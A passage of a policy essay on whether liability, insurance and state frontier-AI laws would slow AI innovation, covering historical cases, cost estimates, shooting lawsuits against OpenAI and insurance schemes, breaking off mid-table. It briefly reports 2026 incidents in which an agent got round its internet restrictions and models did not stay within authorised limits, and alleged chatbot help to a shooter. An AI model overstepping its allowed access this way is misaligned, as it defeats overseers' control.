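The best evidence that liability can seriously damage innovation comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and could afford to pay. Other large suppliers saw that they could be sued too, and many stopped selling to makers of all kinds of implants.

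In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) used American medical-device patents from 1985 to 1995 to compare implants with other devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants because those products had themselves failed. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers. DuPont's own polymer research did not suffer, because implants were a tiny part of its market.

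Congress responded in 1998 by exempting suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later, although Galasso and Luo do not claim to have measured how much of the recovery the law caused. They estimate the cost of the lost devices at no less than $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided.

They say the same thing could happen in AI, because its harms are hard to predict and many of the businesses building on a large supplier's product are too small to pay damages. If suits over biological misuse threatened to cost a frontier developer more than it earned from biologists, it could, like DuPont, stop serving them and keep its other customers. Small companies developing drugs would then lose a tool, but the developer's own research might not slow, so a count of new frontier models would not reflect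 the loss.

The comparison is weaker on blame because DuPont sold a general-purpose plastic and left its customers to test the implants, while a frontier developer designs and tests the model and often runs it on its own servers. An implant company with that role would not have qualified for the 1998 exemption. The study gives Congress a good reason to protect suppliers that have no control over a dangerous use, but a much weaker one to protect a developer that could have stopped it.

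### What happened to small aircraft

The American small-aircraft industry is the favorite example of opponents of liability. It shipped about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. According to the aviation news outlet AIN (2024), most people in the industry mainly blamed lawsuits, many of them over aircraft more than 40 years old. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most suits against a manufacturer once an aircraft was 18 years old.

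Shipments rose to 2,816 by 2000. FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover* reports that government investigators considered the Act the most important cause, but also credited a strong economy and the growth of shared ownership. Graham Warwick reports that the manufacturers' trade association told Congress research spending had risen by 150% in five years. That figure is directly relevant to innovation, but it comes from the industry that had lobbied for the law. Even after the recovery, shipments were less than a sixth of their 1978 level, so either the damage was lasting or lawsuits had caused only part of the decline. The early 1980s also brought two recessions and very high interest rates.

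Liability may even have made flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that a 775% rise in liability expenses between 1976 and 1986 cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. Pilots kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%, and some bought homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The economist Alex Tabarrok and his colleague Eric Helland studied what happened when an aircraft turned 18 and its maker's liability ended. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok reports that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, apparently because pilots and owners took more care.

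Very little of that extra care would carry over to misuse. The software makers and banks that criminals attack might take more precautions, but a criminal does not become more careful when the model's developer is immune from liability. The homebuilt planes are a closer parallel, because if liability made mainstream models expensive or restrictive, some users, including honest ones, would switch to models with fewer safeguards.

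The Act does not shield a manufacturer that knowingly concealed safety information from the aviation regulator, and it lets people who were not aboard the aircraft sue even after 18 years, according to AVweb's *GARA*. Victims of catastrophic misuse are usually strangers to the developer, like a family whose house is hit by a plane, so an AI law that copied the Act faithfully would leave their claims intact. It would also do little for a company that replaces its models every few months, except where copies of an open-weight model stay in use for years.

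### Rules that begin at a certain size

French companies face much more demanding labour laws once they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and meet other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that unusually few companies just below the threshold innovated. These companies also responded with less innovation than others when demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control. They seem to have avoided growing to a size that would bring the extra costs.

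By an economic model's estimate, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation across the French economy by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the estimated loss comes from companies above the size threshold, so exempting small companies does not remove it. But the rules discouraged only minor improvements, and the number of radical patents did not fall. A company that was going to cross the threshold anyway seems to have preferred a big invention that made crossing it worthwhile.

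A company just below one of the thresholds in frontier AI bills might hold back in the same way. The French result applies poorly to a company far above the threshold, because the cost of a works council grows with the payroll, while a developer ten times larger does not need ten times as many safety plans. Strict liability is closer to the French case, because expected damages rise as more people use a model and so can act like a tax on growth.

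### Apps after the EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is often cited as a warning against regulating technology. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that developers could not tell in advance which ideas would succeed. The researchers estimate that, in the long run, consumers lost about a third of the value they got from apps.

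A reply from researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) seriously weakens the first of these findings. Google was removing outdated and poor-quality apps at about the same time, and more than 116,000 disappeared in a single day almost two months before GDPR took effect. Apple's store also had to comply with the law, but it lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much as it had before. The removal of old apps doesn't explain the fall in new ones as well, but the Oxford researchers think stricter checks by Google contributed to it.

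A survey by Janßen and colleagues suggests a smaller effect. Of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already left the business, so it probably understates the losses.

App developers are often very small, and GDPR applied to nearly all of them, whereas frontier rules usually exempt small companies. The study would be much more relevant if a state extended frontier duties to every business that builds on a model. Some of the businesses that gave up would otherwise have succeeded, and nobody could have known in advance which ones.

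### What frontier rules have cost so far

There are few independent estimates of what frontier rules cost developers, and the figures opponents quote are often about other laws. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, for example, cites a projection that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. That law deals mainly with discrimination and also covers businesses that merely use AI. Even if the projection is right, it is weak evidence about the effects of California's SB 53, New York's frontier law, which takes effect only in January 2027, or the EU's duties for the most powerful models.

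A legal duty adds costs only when it requires work a company would not have done anyway. The leading developers had begun testing for dangerous abilities and publishing safety plans before SB 53 required any disclosure, so the law would cost them less than it would cost a competitor that had done neither.

In a hypothetical case, a developer that employed 100 people at $500,000 each to meet its legal duties would pay $50 million a year. If it earned $10 billion a year from its newest model, delaying the release by one month would postpone or lose about $830 million. A legislature that worries about innovation should therefore look first at whether a rule delays releases. Requiring a regulator's approval might cause a delay, but requiring developers to publish a safety plan need not.

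Nothing in the public record of 2026 suggests that SB 53 visibly slowed innovation. After it took effect in January, Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, announced Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. No leading developer appears to have left California because of the law. Leaving would probably achieve little, because a developer would still want customers there.

Investment has boomed as well. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. This doesn't prove that rules are harmless, because nobody knows what the companies would have spent without them. If spending would otherwise have grown by 80%, rules would have reduced it by about $12 billion in one year, and investment would still have boomed. Much of the money also goes to data centres outside California,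 and investors may have expected Congress to override state laws. At most, the boom shows that a modest disclosure law did not deter investors. It provides no evidence about strict liability, which no state has imposed on frontier developers.

A better test would copy the French study and check whether companies train models with just under 10^26 operations to avoid the rules. But so few companies train models near that size that one company's unrelated decision could create or hide such a pattern.

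### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) is the most prominent attempt to estimate what state AI laws cost. It estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $39 billion through cheaper contracts and bring in $561 billion in extra tax revenue from AI-driven economic growth.

The tax figure rests on the assumption that preemption would be responsible for all of AI's economic gains. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, takes a Penn Wharton estimate that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035 and adds the full gain to the official economic forecast. In effect, he compares a country that has preemption and AI with one that has neither, although companies were already using AI widely under state laws when he wrote.

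Wagener assumes, rather than measures, a smaller effect on government contracts, where preemption accounts for a 20% increase in the use of AI. If preemption also accounted for only a fifth of the added tax revenue, the $561 billion would fall to about $112 billion, and the total to about $151 billion.

Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (CCIA, 2025), published six months earlier, used the same general method and reached a total less than half as large.

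| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed productivity gain for workers using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Assumed increase in AI use from preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on government contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra output over ten years credited to preemption | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

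Wagener assumed a smaller benefit to each worker in the later version, but the total more than doubled because that version used a different forecast of AI's effect on the economy. Neither version subtracts any harm that state laws might prevent. Both cover every state law that singles out AI, and Wagener counts 131 such laws enacted in 2025 alone. Very few of these laws concern catastrophic misuse, so the estimate is almost useless for deciding what frontier developers should owe the public.

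Wagener's complaint about conflicting laws is more reasonable. He argues that one large state could make a type of AI product unavailable nationwide if its liability rules led insurers to refuse cover. In a similar case, implant suppliers withdrew from a whole market after suits over particular products. A single national standard would reduce that risk, but so would states agreeing on the same duties.

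### Competition with China

Supporters of light-touch rules often add that the United States cannot risk slowing down while China does not. In January 2026 a coalition of organisations told Congress that conflicting state rules threatened national security (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter*, 2026).

The argument is strong even if each rule causes little delay, because the American lead appears to be short. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trail the frontier by about four months. If that is a fair guide to the American lead, a rule that delayed every American release by a month would use up a quarter of it. On this view, duties meant to prevent catastrophic misuse could make it more likely. If Chinese developers took the lead and published their models, criminals everywhere could use the most capable systems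 without any safeguards that American law could require. American defenders would also lose their head start in finding and repairing flaws.

A permanent slowdown would reduce the American lead over China more than a fixed delay would. If every American release came a month late, the lead would shrink by a month once and then stay the same. If rules instead slowed American progress by 5.7%, the French figure, while China's continued as before, the United States would lose about 0.7 months of progress a year, and a four-month lead would disappear in roughly six years. The French figure is based on patents rather than months of AI progress, so the example only shows how a small effect can accumulate.

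China regulates AI too. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a government security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the Chinese public. In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents because of new rules. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, from the New York State Senate, points out that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States, and that this has not stopped it from catching up.

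That reply is weaker than it seems. Chinese companies might have caught up sooner without the rules, and it is easier to catch up with the frontier than to advance it. China's rules also deal largely with what public services may say and do, so they may barely affect how companies train models. The rules do show that American companies bound by a new law would not be competing with companies from a country that has no rules, and that a government can restrict AI products while its developers remain a few months behind the frontier.

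The effect on the lead also depends on the kind of duty. A duty to protect models better against theft, or against rivals that train on their answers without permission, could lengthen the lead. A disclosure law that takes staff time but doesn't delay releases would hardly affect it. The argument about competition with China is strongest against slow government approval and against strict liability for open-weight models, which could leave that market to Chinese developers. If the concern is national security, Congress could set a short deadline for any government review and let the release go ahead if officials miss it.

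### Delays caused by safety failures

Some supporters of regulation argue that it helps innovation, because people will not use a technology they distrust. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, point to aviation, where the risk of a fatal accident on a flight in the United States fell from 1 in 25,000 in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in recent years. They credit safety rules but do not separate their effect from that of better engines, navigation and training. They also cite the strict drug trials that followed the thalidomide disaster, in which more than 10,000 babies were born with severe abnormalities. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the American law that required these trials and argued in 1973 that requiring proof that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, deterred innovation.

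Medical devices provide better evidence. Galasso and Luo describe their earlier finding that news coverage of accidents with CT scanners, which use X-rays to image the body, led the industry to innovate more, especially to limit radiation. They also cite Matthew Grennan and Robert Town's finding that rigorous tests of coronary stents, which hold arteries open, encouraged doctors to adopt the stents. A safety rule can help a market grow when buyers cannot judge quality for themselves.

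Frontier AI developers also had failures in 2026 that delayed their work. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced another pause after an agent got round its internet restrictions, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. A two-week pause uses up about 4% of a year's work on the affected training. No American law had required OpenAI to stop.

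These pauses are good evidence that poor safety can slow development, but weaker evidence that regulation would speed it up. SB 53 was already in force when the agents escaped, and it did not prevent the breach. A law would have saved time only if it had made OpenAI isolate its tests properly beforehand, and if doing so had taken less time than the pauses that followed. The pauses delayed development rather than customers' use of AI, and they followed rogue-agent incidents rather than misuse. Nobody knows how customers or governments would react to a catastrophic attack by criminals using a commercial model. An emergency ban on the most capable models could delay the industry by far more than a few weeks.

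## Whether lawsuits and insurance can deal with a catastrophe

Someone who sues a developer over catastrophic misuse has to win several legal arguments before a jury hears the case, and may then find that the developer cannot pay. No American court appears to have decided whether a developer owes damages to strangers for a crime that a customer planned using its model.

The closest test is the litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University (FSU), which killed two people. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court on 10 May 2026. The suspect, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty to murder, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that, over months of conversations, ChatGPT identified guns from Ikner's photographs, explained how to use them and failed to recognise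 that he was planning an attack.

By late September, OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss the claims over the FSU shooting. The victims' families and survivors have since amended their suits, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the amended suits too. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported this second request on 25 November, when it was still pending.

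### Whether a developer owes strangers anything

Florida courts generally find a duty of care when someone creates a foreseeable zone of risk. Joshi's lawyers invoke that test, alleging that OpenAI's product created "a substantial zone of danger". OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

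The plaintiffs in a second group of cases have better evidence of what OpenAI knew. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged Van Rootselaar's account for conversations about gun violence, and the company had closed it in June 2025 without telling the police. The plaintiffs say two employees thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for a report. In November it asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

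One plaintiff relies on a 1976 California Supreme Court ruling that psychotherapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

Both groups of cases depend partly on whether a company must report a dangerous customer. The shops and clinics in the $2 billion case would have a more direct complaint, that the developer sold the criminals the means of attack without working safeguards. They could still sue on that ground if a court ruled only that OpenAI had no duty to call the police, but not if it ruled more broadly that a developer owes no duty to people its customers attack.

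Their best precedent may be a ruling about the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2003 Alvin Hellerstein, a federal judge in New York, refused to dismiss claims against the airlines and Boeing over deaths and injuries on the ground. He let the plaintiffs argue that Boeing should have designed cockpit doors that kept hijackers out. Like a model's safeguards, a cockpit door is meant to stop a criminal from turning a useful machine into a weapon. But hijacking was a familiar crime that federal rules already required airlines to guard against, and nearly all the injury and death claims settled before trial.

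### Whether the model made the difference

Joshi must also show that ChatGPT contributed to her husband's death. She alleges that Ikner first tried to fire a shotgun, relying on ChatGPT's instructions, but that it failed to discharge and he then used a handgun. The shotgun instructions killed nobody, so her case depends on the other help and on ChatGPT's failure to raise an alarm.

Much of the other help was ordinary information. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) calls it misguided to base liability on these conversations, in which ChatGPT allegedly described basic features of guns and said when the student union was crowded. A student could have learned the busy hours by walking past the building. OpenAI likewise argues that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third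 Party' Crime* (2026).

The claim about the missing alarm avoids that problem but depends on a longer chain of events. Suppose a human reviewer had a 70% chance of reporting Ikner, the police had an 80% chance of acting on the report, and they then had an 80% chance of stopping him. The overall chance of preventing the attack would be about 45%, and a plaintiff normally has to prove a chance of more than 50%.

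The shops and clinics would only have to show that a working filter would have stopped the group, not guess what the police would have done. That is easiest to prove soon after a new ability appears, when only one or two companies' models have it.

If victims could prove that the group had used one of two companies' models, but not which one, a California rule from 1948 might help them. The rule comes from a case in which two hunters carelessly fired towards the plaintiff, who could not tell whose shot had hit him. The court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. The rule applies only if both defendants were careless, so it could fail if one of the developers had good safeguards.

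### Evidence in the developer's files

Chat logs can show what an attacker asked, what the model answered and whether a warning reached the company's staff. In the FSU case, much of this is already public. According to Orlando Weekly, the news site Florida Phoenix reviewed 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, the last sent minutes before the shooting.

OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge killer's full account history kept under seal, saying disclosure could harm the Canadian police investigation. The provincial government and the school district, which are both suing, say this would hide more than 29,000 messages, and they propose blacking out only the sensitive parts. The judge has set a hearing for 17 December 2026 on the Wall Street Journal publisher's request to open the records. She will also hear OpenAI's request to have the case tried in British Columbia.

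Courts can order disclosure on a much larger scale. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) describes how a federal judge in January 2026 upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised chat logs in a copyright case. But plaintiffs usually get such records only after their case has survived a motion to dismiss. Before that, the shops and clinics would have to write a convincing complaint with no suspect in custody, and perhaps without knowing which model the criminals had used. If the group had bought access on terms under which the developer kept no records, there might be no logs to demand.

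### Section 230 and free speech

Joshi's lawyers expect OpenAI to invoke Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for other people's posts. They argue that ChatGPT composes its replies rather than storing what users post, so the information is OpenAI's own. The statute's wording favours them, because it does not protect anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information.

Plaintiffs can also avoid the section by attacking a product's design rather than its content. Lawyers did this in a California case about social media, and in March a jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. In both sets of shooting cases, OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a product, and in the Tumbler Ridge litigation it calls ChatGPT a dynamic online service.

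OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment, which guarantees freedom of speech, protects conversations with a chatbot. Joshi has told the court that it does not protect OpenAI from the suit, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. The main early ruling came in a case over a teenager's suicide. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025 to dismiss the claims on First Amendment grounds, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Other judges do not have to follow her ruling, and the companies in that case later agreed to settle, so no appeal court reviewed it.

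Courts have ruled both ways in older cases about books. In 1991 a federal appeal court rejected a suit by two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia, because it did not regard the ideas in a book as a product. In 1997 another appeal court let the relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. A developer that trains its model to refuse to help criminals has no such intention.

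The speech defence would probably be stronger after a biological attack than in the $2 billion case, because a model that explains a laboratory method does something close to what a textbook does. An agent that scans and breaks into a company's network is carrying out an act, and typing the commands for a break-in does not make it speech protected by the First Amendment.

### What the government cases can decide

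State and federal officials have also opened cases, and several cite the rogue agents of 2026. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the Hugging Face breach. In September, a federal judge found that the court lacked jurisdiction over the suit's consumer-protection claims and sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

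On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, this time citing the breach. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. He argues that under Florida's consumer law the state doesn't have to prove irreparable harm, only that it will probably win, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request in late October but mentioned no decision.

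The tabloid RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States Accusing ChatGPT of 'Coaching' Children* (2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to children, and that Kansas's attorney general cited rogue agents in a court filing. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

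A victory for Florida would establish that OpenAI had deceived its customers or treated them unfairly, but not that it had a duty to strangers whom a criminal attacks. The injunction could affect misuse more directly, because an outside approver might test whether a new model helps criminals. But a county judge would have to decide who could give that approval and by what standard, matters a licensing statute would normally specify.

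A ruling against a company over its rogue agents might not help victims of misuse either. Ramakrishnan wants judges to create a "malfunction doctrine" within negligence law. Under it, if a model behaved much as a criminal would, or clearly fell short of what people could legitimately expect of a safe model, the victim could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. This would help someone if an agent emptied their account without being told to. It is less clear that a model has malfunctioned when it does what a criminal tells it, unless the developer had led people to expect the model to refuse.

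### When the damages exceed what the developer owns

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion available to pay damages skips the $200 million safeguard because the safeguard would reduce its expected damages by only $100 million a year. If the $50 billion disaster then happened, victims would recover at most 40% of their losses.

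The largest developers may be able to pay more than that. OpenAI reported a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, according to Joshi's complaint. Shareholders with that much to lose have good reason to fear a $50 billion judgment. But the valuation depends heavily on expected profits, which a catastrophe could destroy just as victims sought compensation. A severe pandemic could also cost several trillion dollars. Victims may also have to find out which of a company's legal entities holds the money. Joshi sued 11 OpenAI entities, one of which she describes as a shell company.

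A developer might also expect the government to step in. Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the president signed a law that limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover. It also created a public fund that paid about $7 billion to victims and families, who gave up most of their rights to sue. The fund was quick and humane, but a company that expects another one has less reason to prepare.

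The punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses would collect money while the developer still had some. But some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages. Two awards of $10 billion each, the amount in the earlier example, would use up the developer's $20 billion before the disaster they were meant to prevent.

### How insurance can restore the incentive

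If the law makes the developer insure against the full $50 billion, the insurer can expect to pay out, on average, $500 million a year without the safeguard and $250 million with it. An insurer that can tell how much the safeguard lowers the risk will lower its premium to match, so the developer will spend $200 million on the safeguard to save $250 million in premiums.

| Developer's position | What the safeguard saves it each year | Does it buy the safeguard? |
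|---|---|---|
| $20 billion of assets, no insurance | $100 million | No |
| Insured for $50 billion, premium reflects the safeguard | $250 million | Yes |
| Insured for $50 billion, same premium either way | Nothing | No |

The bottom row shows moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If the insurer cannot judge safeguards, having insurance is worse than having none.

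Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out the conditions under which insurance reduces harm. First, something must be making companies take too little care, such as an inability to pay, a race for market share, overconfidence or the hope of a bailout. Second, the insurer must do enough to outweigh moral hazard. It can inspect the company, price that company's risks individually, make the company bear part of each loss and refuse cover if the company ignores safety conditions. The insurer can also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

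Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that injure people who aren't the company's customers. Customers punish a company whose product hurts them, so it already has a market incentive to protect them, but it has no such incentive to protect a clinic that someone uses the product to attack. Critics point to insurers that underpriced their policies to win business, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information.

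For this reason Trout does not favour a general requirement to buy AI insurance. He would require cover only for catastrophes and encourage the major developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. He would ban pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because the loss would stay within the same business. A single insurer would not lose customers to a laxer rival, although its members might use it to hinder new competitors. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but he says it did not fund this research.

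Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a liability rule to go with the insurance. Developers' liability for catastrophes would be strict but limited, so an insurer would know the most it could owe. It would also be exclusive, so the developer would pay instead of its suppliers and business customers. Exclusive liability spares victims years of argument among defendants. But if it also protected everyone else whose carelessness contributed, the maker of the payment software in the $2 billion case would owe nothing, although it might have been able to fix the flaws more cheaply than anyone else.

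The limit leaves the largest disasters uncovered. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout suggests that the government insure these disasters itself and charge each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of its risk. The fee would give developers a reason to become safer even though no company could pay for such a disaster. This would work only if the experts could tell safer developers from more dangerous ones.

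### Insurers that want to leave

Private insurers have so far shown more interest in avoiding AI risks than in covering them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

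Insurers can absorb one large claim more easily than thousands of claims with the same cause. If a thousand companies use the same model, one method of bypassing its safeguards could expose all of them in the same week. Insurers limit their exposure to cyberattacks for a similar reason, and since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. If a foreign government's hackers shut down a clinic, the clinic might therefore be unable to collect from the hackers, the developer or its own insurer.

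These exclusions are poor evidence that frontier AI is uninsurable. Ordinary home insurance in the United States has excluded nuclear accidents for decades because Congress and the industry built a separate system to pay for them.

### How nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries are paid for

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear plant must carry as much insurance as is privately available, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each reactor. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion, which is the limit on the industry's liability. If damages exceed that limit, Congress has promised only to consider what else to do.

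A 1986 law set up a different arrangement for vaccine injuries, after many lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose pays for a national fund, and an injured person claims from the fund before suing anybody.

| | Nuclear accidents | Vaccine injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Plant operators and their insurers | Vaccine buyers, through a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents |
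| Limit | About $16 billion per accident | $250,000 for a death and $250,000 for pain and suffering, but no fixed limit on medical costs or lost earnings |
| What victims must prove | After a major accident, that it caused their injury | That the vaccine caused the injury, which the law presumes for some listed conditions |
| What the industry gets | A cap on its total liability | Protection from most lawsuits, including all claims over design |

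The nuclear scheme gives each operator a financial interest in how well the others run their plants. It also suits an industry of large companies. If six frontier developers shared $16 billion equally, each would owe about $2.7 billion after a catastrophe, which the largest could pay. A pool could also compensate victims who knew that criminals had used a member's model but could not prove whose. Nuclear law covers sabotage, so victims can have a valid claim even when a criminal caused the harm. But it excludes acts of war, and lawmakers designing an AI scheme would have to decide whether a state-backed cyberattack counts as one.

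The comparison is weaker because reactors at different sites rarely fail together, while one technique may get past several developers' safeguards. The $16 billion may also be far too little, since compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has come to several times that amount.

A fund like the one for vaccines would fill slowly. If five developers each earned $10 billion a year and paid in 1%, they would contribute $500 million a year. The fund could cover the $2 billion attack after four years, but a $50 billion disaster only after a century, so it would need a government guarantee. A list of presumed injuries would also be hard to write for misuse, because doctors know the rare side effects of a vaccine, but a criminal with a model can cause almost any kind of harm.

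In both cases the public gets the protection of regulation as well as compensation. The government licenses every reactor and approves every vaccine before anyone may use it. Both industries accepted some of the strictest regulation in the country along with their limits on liability, so they are poor precedents for a company that wants limited liability without having to get a licence.

### When it is cheaper not to know

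Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suits against developers, but argues that liability alone can make the public less safe. Society relies on developers to discover what their models can do, and a company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to investigate, because its findings may become evidence against it.

In the earlier example, a developer has $20 billion of assets and a 1% yearly chance of a disaster. Suppose a jury would call it careless 30% of the time if it had never tested for the weakness that the criminals used, and 90% of the time if it had found the weakness and released the model anyway. Its expected damages are $60 million a year if it doesn't test and $180 million if it tests but doesn't repair the weakness. Repairing the weakness costs $200 million a year, so the cheapest option is not to test.

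Monitoring that might have saved lives has made OpenAI easier to sue over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Its system flagged the shooter's account and its staff discussed it, and the plaintiffs have built their suits on those facts. In the FSU case, by contrast, OpenAI can say that it did not know what Ikner was planning.

The usual reply is that a jury may also blame a company for skipping a test that its competitors ran. If that raised the 30% in the example to more than 90%, not testing would become the more expensive choice. But the threat of blame works only for tests that have become standard, and does little to encourage a developer to look for a danger that nobody has yet thought of.

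Strict liability removes a company's incentive to appear ignorant of the danger, because the company must pay damages however careful it was. It would still have a reason to keep poor records, since logs can prove that its model played a part in the crime. An insurer could require tests as a condition of cover, as long as its clients did not pay it to ignore risks.

Ramakrishnan's own answer is to regulate before any harm occurs, with officials or neutral outside experts making sure that developers investigate the risks. Aviation law offers a model for combining this with lawsuits. Congress bars the official report on an air crash from evidence in suits for damages so that investigators can concentrate on the cause, but victims may still use the underlying facts. A law could likewise bar a developer's reports to a safety agency from evidence while letting victims' lawyers use the chat logs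 and test results. That would encourage developers to be candid with the agency, though a developer could still protect itself by not testing for a risk at all.

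## Disclosure, audits and who should make the rules

Lawsuits come after the harm, so a government that wants developers to look for dangers earlier has to write rules for them. American states have done this before Congress, which has drafted several bills on frontier AI but passed none. The White House has tried to restrain the states without replacing their laws with a federal one.

### From a veto to three state laws

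California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have gone further than any frontier law a state has adopted since. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. A violation that caused harm could have drawn a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training.

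The bill divided AI researchers as well as companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies modern AI, supported it. Anthropic, which had won amendments, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that developers would stop publishing open models if they had to answer for what other people did with them. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models according to their size and cost rather than their use, although a small specialised model could be just as dangerous.

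That objection cannot have been the whole reason for the veto, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. But SB 53 left out the duty to make a model reasonably safe. Similarly, the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended version has no such ban. Illinois then based SB 315 on the same approach.

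| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
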